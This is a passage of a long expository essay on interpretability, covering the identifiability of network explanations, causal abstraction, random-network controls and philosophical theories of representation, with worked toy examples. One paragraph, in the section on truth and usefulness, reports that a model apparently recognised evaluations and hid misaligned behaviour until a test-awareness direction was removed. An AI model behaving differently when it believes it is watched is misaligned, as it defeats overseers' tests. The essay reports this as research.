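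Another participant then asked whether this could become an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. In reply, Keane worked out which ReLU units are on at each step. Once that pattern is known, every step is linear, so all the steps after the second of the two numbers combine into a single matrix. Each of the 90 pairs of positions has its own matrix, which depends mainly on one to three directions.

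This makes the network's behaviour much easier to follow, but it does not estimate the network's accuracy. The calculation includes only the two largest numbers, and with those alone the network is always right. Its usual error rate of 4.7 per cent must come from the other eight numbers.

### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center is no longer mainly trying to make networks understandable to people. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research aims for with its own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding". An algorithm would calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning.

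The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* achieved this in May 2026 for networks with random weights. Its method passes a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has weights of 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent, each following a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The weighted sum of the inputs then has a standard deviation of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The ReLU sets the negative half of these sums to zero, and a standard formula gives the average activation as 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, without running the unit on any inputs.

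For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at a wide range of compute levels. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. It can also estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* accompanies a technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The technical paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure if it also has information about how the weights were produced. If this is true, someone could, for instance, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

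The method relies on the weights being random. It starts from bell curves and corrects for the simplest departures from them, but training can create more complicated dependencies. For example, three units can be unrelated in pairs but linked as a group if the third is on exactly when only one of the other two is on. A method that tracks only pairs would miss this. The centre suspects that an estimator could handle trained networks if it received advice, updated at every training step, about which dependencies to track, but has not yet shown how to produce that advice. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest, launched in June with at least $100,000 in prizes, that also began with random networks.

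## Is there only one correct explanation of a given network?

Two groups of researchers explained how networks combine rearrangements, one with matrices and the other with cosets, and both had evidence. One group may have been wrong, or the kind of evidence researchers normally accept may not be able to single out one explanation, however much of it they collect.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations allow only one value for it. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, the sum is identifiable but the numbers are not. The weights of a ReLU network are not identifiable from its behaviour, because rescaling a unit's weights can leave that behaviour unchanged. An explanation of the network might still be identifiable, since a researcher can see every weight and activation and change any of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere,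 All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets the field's usual criteria for a good one.

Researchers look for an explanation of a network in two ways. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then work out what its parts do. Others start with an algorithm that could solve the task and look for places in the network that hold its intermediate values. To check a proposed place, they replace its activations with those from a different input and see whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm.

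### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

The task was XOR, or "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and only 18 connections. Each connection could be kept or cut, giving 262,144 combinations, so Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate explanation instead of relying on a search that might miss some.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each description divides a unit's activations into "off" and "on" and assigns the unit a gate that matches its behaviour on every input. The circuits had an average of 535.8 descriptions each, or about 45,500 in total.

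Starting from an algorithm did not lead to a single explanation. With only two candidate algorithms, the researchers found 159 perfect mappings onto the network. Some of these mappings belonged to each algorithm, so the test did not even show which of the two the network used.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the number of tasks it learned. Larger networks have more candidate circuits. A network with five units per hidden layer has 40 connections, and there are more than a trillion ways to keep or cut them. Learning several tasks with the same hidden units did not generally leave a single explanation, though it might be expected to narrow the choice because each unit has to serve every task. The researchers also found the problem outside logic tasks, counting 3,209 working circuits in one part of a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

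### Two explanations of four units

A smaller XOR network, built by hand, shows how this can happen. It has inputs a and b and four hidden ReLU units:

p = max(0, a − b),  q = max(0, b − a)

r = max(0, a + b),  s = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output score is p + q + r − 2s, and the answer is 1 if the score is above 0.5.

| a, b | p | q | r | s | Full score | Score from p and q | Score from r and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
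| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units p and q together give the right answers without the other two hidden units, and so do r and s. The first pair computes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", and the second computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)". Six of the 16 possible subsets of hidden units give the right answer on all four inputs.

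To test the two explanations, we can give the full network the input (0, 0) but set p to 1, its value on (1, 0). The score rises to 1, so the answer changes to 1. The first explanation predicts this change, but in the second, p has no effect on the answer. If we set r to 1 instead, the answer also changes to 1, which the first explanation fails to predict. Each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but neither fully explains the network.

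The explanation that the answer is 1 whenever either circuit outputs 1 also fails, because on the input (1, 0), setting s to 1 lowers the score to 0 although p is still on.

No description in terms of gates passes every test of this kind. After that last change, p, r and s are on, q is off, and the answer is 0. If we instead take the input (1, 1) and set p to 1, the same three units are on, but the score and the answer are both 1. The difference is that r is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Any two of r's three values lead to different answers in some situation, so an on-off description of r always leaves something out.

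Restricting explanations to logic gates keeps the list of candidates finite, so researchers can check them all. But it also excludes arithmetic explanations, which may fit better, as they do here. The count of 45,500 descriptions therefore includes only those built from logic gates.

### Which explanations conflict?

Many of those descriptions are compatible with each other. For example, two of the gate descriptions that Méloux and colleagues list for one XOR network use the same units and differ only in which activations they label 0 and which they label 1. No experiment could distinguish these two, and it doesn't matter which one we choose.

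Explanations can also differ in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so it can't be unique. At one extreme, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. The formula for the four-unit network's score is an example.

Two explanations genuinely conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention. This can happen even when they concern the same units. For example, a network might keep only r and a new unit, t = max(0, a + b − 0.5), with a score of 3r − 4t. When neither, one or both of the inputs are 1, r is 0, 1 or 2, t is 0, 0.5 or 1.5, and the score is 0, 1 or 0. Two descriptions fit all four inputs:

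- r is OR, on at 1 or more, and t is AND, on only at 1.5.
- r is AND, on only at 2, and t is OR, on at 0.5 or more.

In both explanations, the answer is "OR and not AND". They have the same number of gates, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

We can distinguish the two descriptions by swapping activations. If one input is 1 and we replace t's activation with 1.5, the score falls to −3 and the answer becomes 0. The first description predicts this, because AND is now on. The second predicts no change, because OR was already on. There are 12 swaps of this kind, counting each unit's three values separately. The first description predicts all 12 results correctly and the second predicts none.

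A stricter causal test settles this case, but such tests sometimes leave more than one explanation. The 159 mappings, for example, had already passed tests based on swapped activations. The result also depends on where researchers make the swaps. If they cut each circuit out of the four-unit network and experiment on it separately, both explanations pass every test. Only interventions on the full network show that both are incomplete.

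### Circuits in language models

The same question arises in larger networks, where nobody can check every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to find 75 circuits in five Pythia language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers ran the search three times each on common words, rare words and several groups in between.

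The circuits had different connections, but those found for only one group also helped with the others, so the differences don't necessarily mean that the models handle rare words differently. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, partly because models have backup routes and the search keeps only some of them.

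To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers that followed one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these, direct ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference. This check makes the main result more convincing, but it covers only differences between large components, not between features inside them.

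Two circuits can explain the same behaviour without being interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that did not function in the same way. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits are equivalent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

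### When any algorithm fits any network

Matching an algorithm to a network by swapping activations relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its intermediate values correspond to parts of the network, and matching changes to the two always have matching effects.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an example from psychology in which someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". If we replace the activations in the part of the network that supposedly holds the first pair's result with those from a mismatched pair, the answer should become "yes". The share of swaps on which the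 network and the algorithm agree is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

A trained network may not keep the two results in separate units. For example, if d₁ and d₂ record whether each pair differs, one unit might hold d₁ + d₂ and another d₁ − d₂. Swapping either unit's activation would then disturb both results. A researcher can instead recover d₁ as half the sum of the two activations and d₂ as half their difference, swap one of these values, and convert them back into activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network that matched the algorithm only after a similar conversion, a rotation of the activations in one layer.

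Such a conversion is an alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The theorem assumes that:

1. the possible inputs can be numbered, as digital images and texts can;
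2. no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
3. for every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer lead to that answer;
4. the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values;
5. the network solves the task.

The second assumption does much of the work. If every input has its own pattern of activations, a map can act as a lookup table that assigns to each pattern whatever value the algorithm would have computed for that input. A swap then creates a new combination of values. The map can convert this combination back into any activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network need not contain anything like it. (This is a modern relative of Putnam's and Searle's arguments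 that almost any physical system can count as running a program.)

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On a version of the matching-pairs task, flexible maps were over 80 per cent accurate even for networks with random weights. For language models, they used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names and picks the person who isn't giving. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, and also aligned it with small trained models that had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because the networks fail at the task, so the problem is wider than the theorem implies.

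However, a perfect map may exist even if no one can learn it from limited data. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Testing with new names is useful because a map that works only on familiar names has probably learned something about the names instead of how the model processes the sentence. For one algorithm in the matching-pairs task, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent even with flexible maps, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited size.

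### Limiting the maps

The theorem does not apply if the map must be linear, meaning that it can only form weighted sums of activations, as in the example with d₁ and d₂. Linear maps also gave more plausible results in practice. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

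Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map measures the model and the flexible one does not, but they say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Restricting the map also assumes that the network stores information linearly, and some networks don't. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size. The same symbol in two positions therefore lies along a single line, and a linear map can't separate the two occurrences.

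Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They suggest choosing the maps according to what the explanation is for, particularly how well it generalises and predicts. That seems reasonable to me, but it means that the claim "this network implements that algorithm" is incomplete unless we also specify which maps are allowed.

### Testing explanations against random networks

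In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing 1,000 places whose signals are unrelated to the photographs would produce about 50 false positives.

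*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks, where many methods produce plausible explanations even if the weights are random. It proposes a simple control: apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network, and count how often they score at least as well as the original. If k of B copies do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

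If none of 20 copies scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, p can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They first trained probes on BERT to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers came closer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers clearly did better than the randomised copies.

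The other layers may still contain the information. A word's embedding already contains a good deal of information about its part of speech, and much of this remains after a pass through random layers. The control separates what the network has computed from what was already in the embedding.

A third test measured this more directly by using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. R² fell to about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the final layers the difference was statistically clear. So the model does compute something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

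Whether a fully random network is the right control depends on the claim. In the geography test, for instance, the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised only the later layers. They also suggest randomising a single block of the network, rotating its activations, shuffling the labels, or using a copy from partway through training. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation, so researchers should report which one they used.

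### Too many models or too many pathways

Getting a better result on a trained network than on random networks can show that a method has found something specific to the trained network, but not that its explanation is the only one that fits. *Dead Salmons* therefore distinguishes two reasons why more than one explanation can fit.

Underspecification occurs when the observations aren't enough to distinguish between the candidate explanations. For example, two probes may predict a property equally well from different activations, then disagree on new inputs. Researchers usually address this by allowing fewer or simpler explanations. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, like the two circuits in the four-unit XOR network. Limiting the explanations doesn't help much in this case, and researchers need to intervene in more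 ways.

The paper demonstrates this with an even smaller network. Units A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the one with only A and the one with only B. No other rule that treats the units alike could choose between them, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out the circuit with only B. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both.

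To generalise this, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

Here e is an explanation and D measures how far apart the two answers are. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest L. If at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out perfect candidates but cannot create new ones.

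The paper recommends that researchers state which questions they are asking, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. They should also report the remaining error and how much the result varies between runs. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find. This would not solve the problem for large networks, where nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways, but readers would at least know that other explanations had also passed the tests.

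### Truth and usefulness

Some researchers hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. *Dead Salmons* does not reject this view, but points out that it makes identifiability essential, since nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm if another fits the evidence equally well. The paper favours a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Several explanations can then be acceptable, and the best one depends on the purpose.

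The purpose of an explanation matters even in the four-unit XOR network, whose calculations all fit in a small table. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers to ordinary inputs, but neither is enough on its own for someone who wants to stop it from computing XOR. Switching off p and q, as the first explanation would suggest, leaves all four answers unchanged because r and s still produce them.

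The pragmatic view has gained influence partly because complete explanations have proved hard to obtain. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They could find that the original result was misleading without a unique account of how the model recognises a test.

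Practical tasks can also reveal flaws in explanations that look good. The DeepMind team had expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, because the autoencoders' features seemed interpretable, but the classifiers mostly did not. The team says it learned far more from such tasks than from measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations.

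One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have judged Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its applications. A useful method can also have the dead salmon's problem. If it improves some practical result, researchers still need to check whether it would have done so with random features.

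## Does the network represent something, or does the observer supply the meaning?

If the best explanation of a network depends on what someone wants it for, the meaning of the network's activations may also depend on the person interpreting them. A sceptic can put the case in four steps:

1. Anyone who says what a unit represents has to choose which unit to study, which image prior to use in making pictures of it, and which words to use as its label.
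2. Different reasonable choices give different readings.
3. Nothing in the network selects one of these readings as correct.
4. The meaning therefore comes from the observer.

### The argument applied to one unit

Suppose that training went as Sanderson had hoped, and that unit 5 is a unit in the second hidden layer of his digit classifier. Of 1,000 test images, 200 have a loop at the top. Unit 5 is on, with an activation above 0.5, for 190 of these and for 40 of the other 800. Its outgoing weights are 4 to the "9" output and −3 to the "7" output. These numbers are invented, and because the first-layer weights are blobby, there is little reason to expect such a tidy unit in the real network. But if the observer argument works even for this unit, it works for messier ones too.

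Reading a network requires choices, but that alone is little evidence that the observer supplies the meaning. Someone who measures the temperature of a room also chooses a thermometer, a scale and a place to hang it, and those choices don't change how warm the room is.

Plenty of evidence also supports the claim that different choices give different readings. A random direction in the layer can look as meaningful as a unit, and the image prior supplies part of every picture. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, adds that the algorithm adjusts the pixels to excite the unit, and researchers adjust the algorithm until its pictures make sense to them. The project compares this to trying several statistical analyses and keeping the one that gives a significant result. Clear pictures are therefore not evidence that the network itself is intelligible.

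But different readings of a unit can both be true. "Loop at the top" describes what activates unit 5, and "evidence against a 7" describes its effect.

The claim that nothing in the network favours one reading over another is the weakest of the three. Suppose someone proposes that unit 5 responds to the empty lower left corner of a 9. A researcher can black out a few pixels to open the loop of the 9 without changing the corner. If the activation falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the corner reading is wrong. The 12,577 weights and biases that determine unit 5's activation rule out most labels in this way.

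They can't rule out every rival reading. Unit 5 might represent a loop, or it might represent "this pixel pattern", meaning whatever belongs to the exact set of images that turn it on, including the 40 without a loop. No image can count against the second reading, because the unit's own responses define that set.

This isn't enough to establish the sceptic's conclusion, though. Even if nothing in the network favours "loop", something outside it might, such as its training or the job it does. Most theories of content base meaning on such external factors.

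### Content from training and use

A thermometer can be wrong because its function is to show the temperature. A rock warmed by the sun also carries information about the temperature, but it has no such function, so it can't be wrong. People gave the thermometer its function, however, and *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) raises the question of whether something like this represents anything in itself or only for someone. To answer the sceptic, a theory of representation needs functions that don't depend on an observer.

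The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that a state represents something if learning gave the state control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Back-propagation does something close to this. It changes the weight from unit 5 to the "9" output in proportion to unit 5's activation. With a learning rate of 0.1, an image of a 9 that produces an error signal of −0.2 and an activation of 0.9 raises the weight by 0.018. An image of a 1 that produces an error signal of 0.2 and an activation of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.002. The connection grows stronger because unit 5 tends to be on for 9s.

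In that example, training strengthened the connection because the unit's activity correlated with the label "9". Loops mattered only because 9s have them, so on Dretske's account it is unclear why the unit should represent "loop" and not "9".

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls Dretske's project the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, but finds a gap in its treatment of the learning period. In Dretske's earlier theory, a state acquires its content while the system is learning and can misrepresent afterwards. Jerry Fodor objected that the wrong things would have triggered the state during learning too, if the system had encountered them. A smudged 7 that turns on unit 5 today would also have turned it on in the last hour of training, so even then the unit carried the information "loop or smudge".

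The digit classifier has an unusually clear learning period, ending after 30 passes through the images, but this doesn't answer Fodor's objection. A better reply is that if smudged 7s had been common in training, back-propagation would have tended to weaken the response to them or the effect of that response. This is some reason to call the response a mistake, though the argument depends on which images we imagine adding to the training set.

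Training is also gradual. In his review *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, which discusses a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich (1994) asked when a network starts to represent a pattern it is learning, and whether it represents the pattern to a greater degree as it becomes more accurate. He complained that neural network enthusiasts wrote constantly about representation without saying what they meant by it.

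Ruth Millikan argued that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and its ancestors survived because enough of these were food. On her account, the signal that triggers the snap means roughly "food here", because snapping helped those ancestors only when food was there. Critics reply that the same history also fits "fly" and "small dark thing", because the two nearly always occurred together in the frog's pond.

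In the classifier, the output layer uses unit 5. Using it led to correct answers when the digit was an 8 or a 9, so Millikan's approach may give the unit the content "8 or 9". This is a definite answer that nobody made up, but it isn't the label most people would choose after looking at the pictures.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines these ideas. A system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome and a process such as learning has stabilised that behaviour. A state's content is the information that helps to explain how the system performs the task. On this account, "loop" describes a unit's content better than "this pixel pattern" does. Loops differ in size, slant and position, and a unit that responds to all of them helps to explain why the classifier copes with new handwriting. A list of the images that activate the unit doesn't explain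 why they belong together. But "enclosed dark area" might explain the same success equally well, so Shea's theory narrows the choice of labels, though not always to one.

Any theory that bases representation on a network's history has trouble with copies. If a random number generator happened to produce the same 13,002 numbers that training did, the two networks would compute the same answers in the same way. Yet under a strict historical theory, only the trained network would represent anything, because the other never learned. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, but the distinction doesn't help an engineer predict what either network will do.

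### Does the unit do any representing?

William Ramsey objects to the whole approach in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argues that responding reliably to something and then causing the right effect doesn't amount to representing it. The firing pin in a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. If unit 5 goes on when there is a loop and raises the score for 9, we can describe this entirely as cause and effect, and the word "represents" adds nothing to the description.

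Ramsey does accept representations that work like maps. A map's layout corresponds to a town's, and someone can use the map in place of the town to work out a route. The networks that learned modular addition fit this description better than unit 5, because they use the arrangement of the numbers around circles to compute their answers.

The two kinds are hard to separate, as Alex Morgan and others have argued. If larger loops give unit 5 higher activations, the order of its activations matches the order of loop sizes, and later units can use that order. The unit is then a very simple one-dimensional map. Ramsey could reply that it is too simple to count, but he would have to say how much structure is enough.

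### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan keeps the word "represents" but means less by it. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), she considers, for the sake of argument, the possibility that interpreting a network's states is purely heuristic and only helps people keep track of what the network is doing. She defends a similar view as her own in later work, including *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014). In her view, a theory of a mechanism specifies the mathematical function it computes, and descriptions such as "edge" or "loop" are a gloss that connects the mathematics to the task that interests us.

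The network that Lehky and Sejnowski trained on shaded surfaces fits Egan's view, since "edge detector" and "curvature detector" were competing descriptions of the same weighted sums. Her view also explains why a unit moved to a new setting may need a new description even though its mathematics hasn't changed.

A gloss is not arbitrary, since a bad one will mislead people about what the mechanism does. But the view gives up a kind of explanation that many people want from representation. If "loop" is only our gloss, then unit 5's response to the smudged 7 counts as a mistake only relative to our interest in digits, and it can't, as a mistake, explain the wrong answer in the way that a broken part explains a breakdown. Egan would say that the weights and the image explain the answer, and that calling it an error tells us why we care.

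### Patterns that are there to be found

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett takes a position between the sceptic and those who want content to be a fact about the machinery. He considers a pattern real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

Listing whether unit 5 is on or off for each of 10,000 images takes 10,000 bits. Given the figures above, the rule "on when there is a loop at the top" is wrong for 5 per cent of the images. An efficient code can list those 500 exceptions in about 2,900 bits, so the rule saves a great deal and the pattern is real. An observer can ignore the pattern but can't create such a saving by choosing a label. The rule "on when the lower left corner is empty" would probably have so many exceptions that it saved much less.

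Two different rules can each shorten the description of the same data, with different exceptions. Dennett accepts this and denies that there must be a further fact about which rule is correct. That answer is disappointing for someone who wants to know whether unit 5 *really* represents loops or "8 or 9".

The measure also depends on the language of the description and the number of images. "Loop" is short in English, but a program that finds loops in an array of pixels might be long. Unit 5's activation is determined by 12,577 numbers, which take about 101,000 bits to store at eight bits each and leave no exceptions. For 10,000 images, this description is much longer than the loop rule with its exceptions. For a million images, the loop rule's exceptions take about 290,000 bits, so the weights are the shorter description. Dennett's test therefore favours the human label for a small collection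 of images and the exact calculation for a large one.

### Can any system compute anything?

Some philosophers have made a much more general form of the observer argument. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every simple program of a certain kind. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure.

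A traffic light cycles through red, green and amber. A rock warming up over six minutes passes through six different physical states. If an observer labels the first and fourth states "red", the second and fifth "green", and the third and sixth "amber", then under these labels the rock has run the traffic light's program twice. If computing involves nothing more than this, both the rock and a neural network compute whatever an observer likes.

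David Chalmers replied that the labels on the rock describe only what happened. A traffic light with a pedestrian button has a program that also determines what would have happened if somebody had pressed it. A physical system that runs the program must match it in that case too. Chalmers found this requirement too weak by itself, because a system with little more than a clock and a dial can satisfy it for simple programs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each matching a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations among the parts.

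The digit classifier does far better than the rock, because its weights determine the 32 hidden activations for every possible image and what follows if someone changes one of them. Geiger and colleagues see causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. As the previous section explained, Sutter and colleagues proved that causal abstraction still lets every algorithm fit a suitable network if the maps between them are unrestricted.

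Geiger and colleagues accept a generous definition of running an algorithm, but argue that only some true claims that a system runs an algorithm explain anything. An explanation should also predict what happens on untried inputs. Suppose a child succeeds at the matching-pairs task from the previous section, with one pair of shapes and one of faces. If she uses the two-step algorithm described there, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she can tell them apart and still fails, she wasn't using a general representation of sameness.

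A contrived map is built around the old pictures, so it gives no reason to expect success on arrows. In some experiments, variables located with simple linear maps helped to predict how a language model would do on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This is better evidence against the sceptic than an argument about definitions, because observers can't make a prediction come true by choosing labels.

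### Where an algorithm's variables get their content

Causal abstraction also suggests how a unit in the middle of a network could have content, assuming that the inputs already stand for faces and the output for "yes" or "no". If an algorithm has a variable that is 1 whenever the two faces match, and later steps use it accordingly, that variable represents "same expression" because of its place in the algorithm. A group of units that plays the same causal role in a network inherits that content. On this account, a single unit, a direction in a layer or something more abstract can carry the content.

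The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meaning. In the digit classifier, people supplied that meaning by scanning handwriting and deciding that the tenth output means 9. A sceptic could fairly object that the account therefore still depends on an observer. But once the meanings of the inputs and outputs are fixed, the weights determine which interpretations of the layers between them work.

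The classifier's errors are also hard to interpret as misrepresentation. Suppose the algorithm "find a loop, then choose between 7 and 9" fits the classifier except on some smudged 7s, while another algorithm, "find a loop or this kind of smudge", fits it perfectly. If we always choose the algorithm that fits better, unit 5 never misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that misrepresentation may depend on preferring a slightly less accurate algorithm. The reason for preferring it might be that it is simpler and predicts new cases better, or that the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and corrects them. Training corrected the classifier's errors, but nothing does so once training stops.

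### Networks that store propositions

Unit 5 was a convenient example because it seemed to have one job. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes Network A, in which no part seemed to have a single job. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence was coded as 16 bits, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second for fur. The network learned to output more than 0.9 for ten true sentences and less than 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

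They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In an old-fashioned computer model of memory, adding a fact means adding an item that anyone can point to. Network B's weights and biases differed from the first network's throughout, and no particular difference corresponded to the new fact.

They argued from this that if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as we usually understand them do not exist. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items that a person can gain or lose individually and that cause particular thoughts. Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying because he knows that the hotel is closed, or because he knows that the train is out of service, and we assume there is a fact about which belief he used. In Network A, every sentence uses many of the same weights, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether one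 stored proposition had played a role.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered the reply that a belief is the pattern of activations that a sentence produces. For example, "Dogs have fur" gives the four hidden units the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They answered that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people keep their beliefs while they sleep. They also rejected the idea that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all the dispositions and nobody can separate one from another.

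Egan found a gap in this argument. A proposition may still have distinct effects even if no part of the network is devoted to it alone. The gene for sickle cell anaemia, for example, has a distinct role in causing the disease, although its complicated chemical structure may have no distinct role in the theories of biochemistry. She also mentioned a very simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

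The same might be possible in Network A, because with full connections between layers it has 73 weights and biases and only 16 trained answers. There may well be a way to adjust many weights together that reverses one answer and leaves the other 15 unchanged. Such an adjustment would show that a distributed fact can still be separable, though not that the network stores it the way a person stores a belief.

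Clark's reply goes further, because it rejects the demand for inner items. In *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), he argues that a useful description can group together mechanisms that differ physically, and that beliefs may be groupings of this kind. He develops the point in *Dealing in Futures*. We use sentences to describe cooking and geology without supposing there are sentences inside a stew or a mountain. When we say that Pepa believes the sun will shine, we attribute the belief to Pepa as a whole. We are describing a wide range of things she can do and say, which many different inner processes could support.

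Taken strictly, this would mean that anything that behaves in the right way has beliefs, including a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table. Stich reports that Clark excludes such cases by adding two conditions. To grasp a concept, a being must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept before, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the first condition, which would imply that the cat has no beliefs, a conclusion his family would not accept.

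Clark's reply weakens the argument about beliefs, but it is little help for interpreting unit 5, because it defends ordinary descriptions by applying them to the whole system. By that standard, the digit classifier as a whole might "take this for a 9" even if no unit inside it stands for a loop.

### Meaning as position

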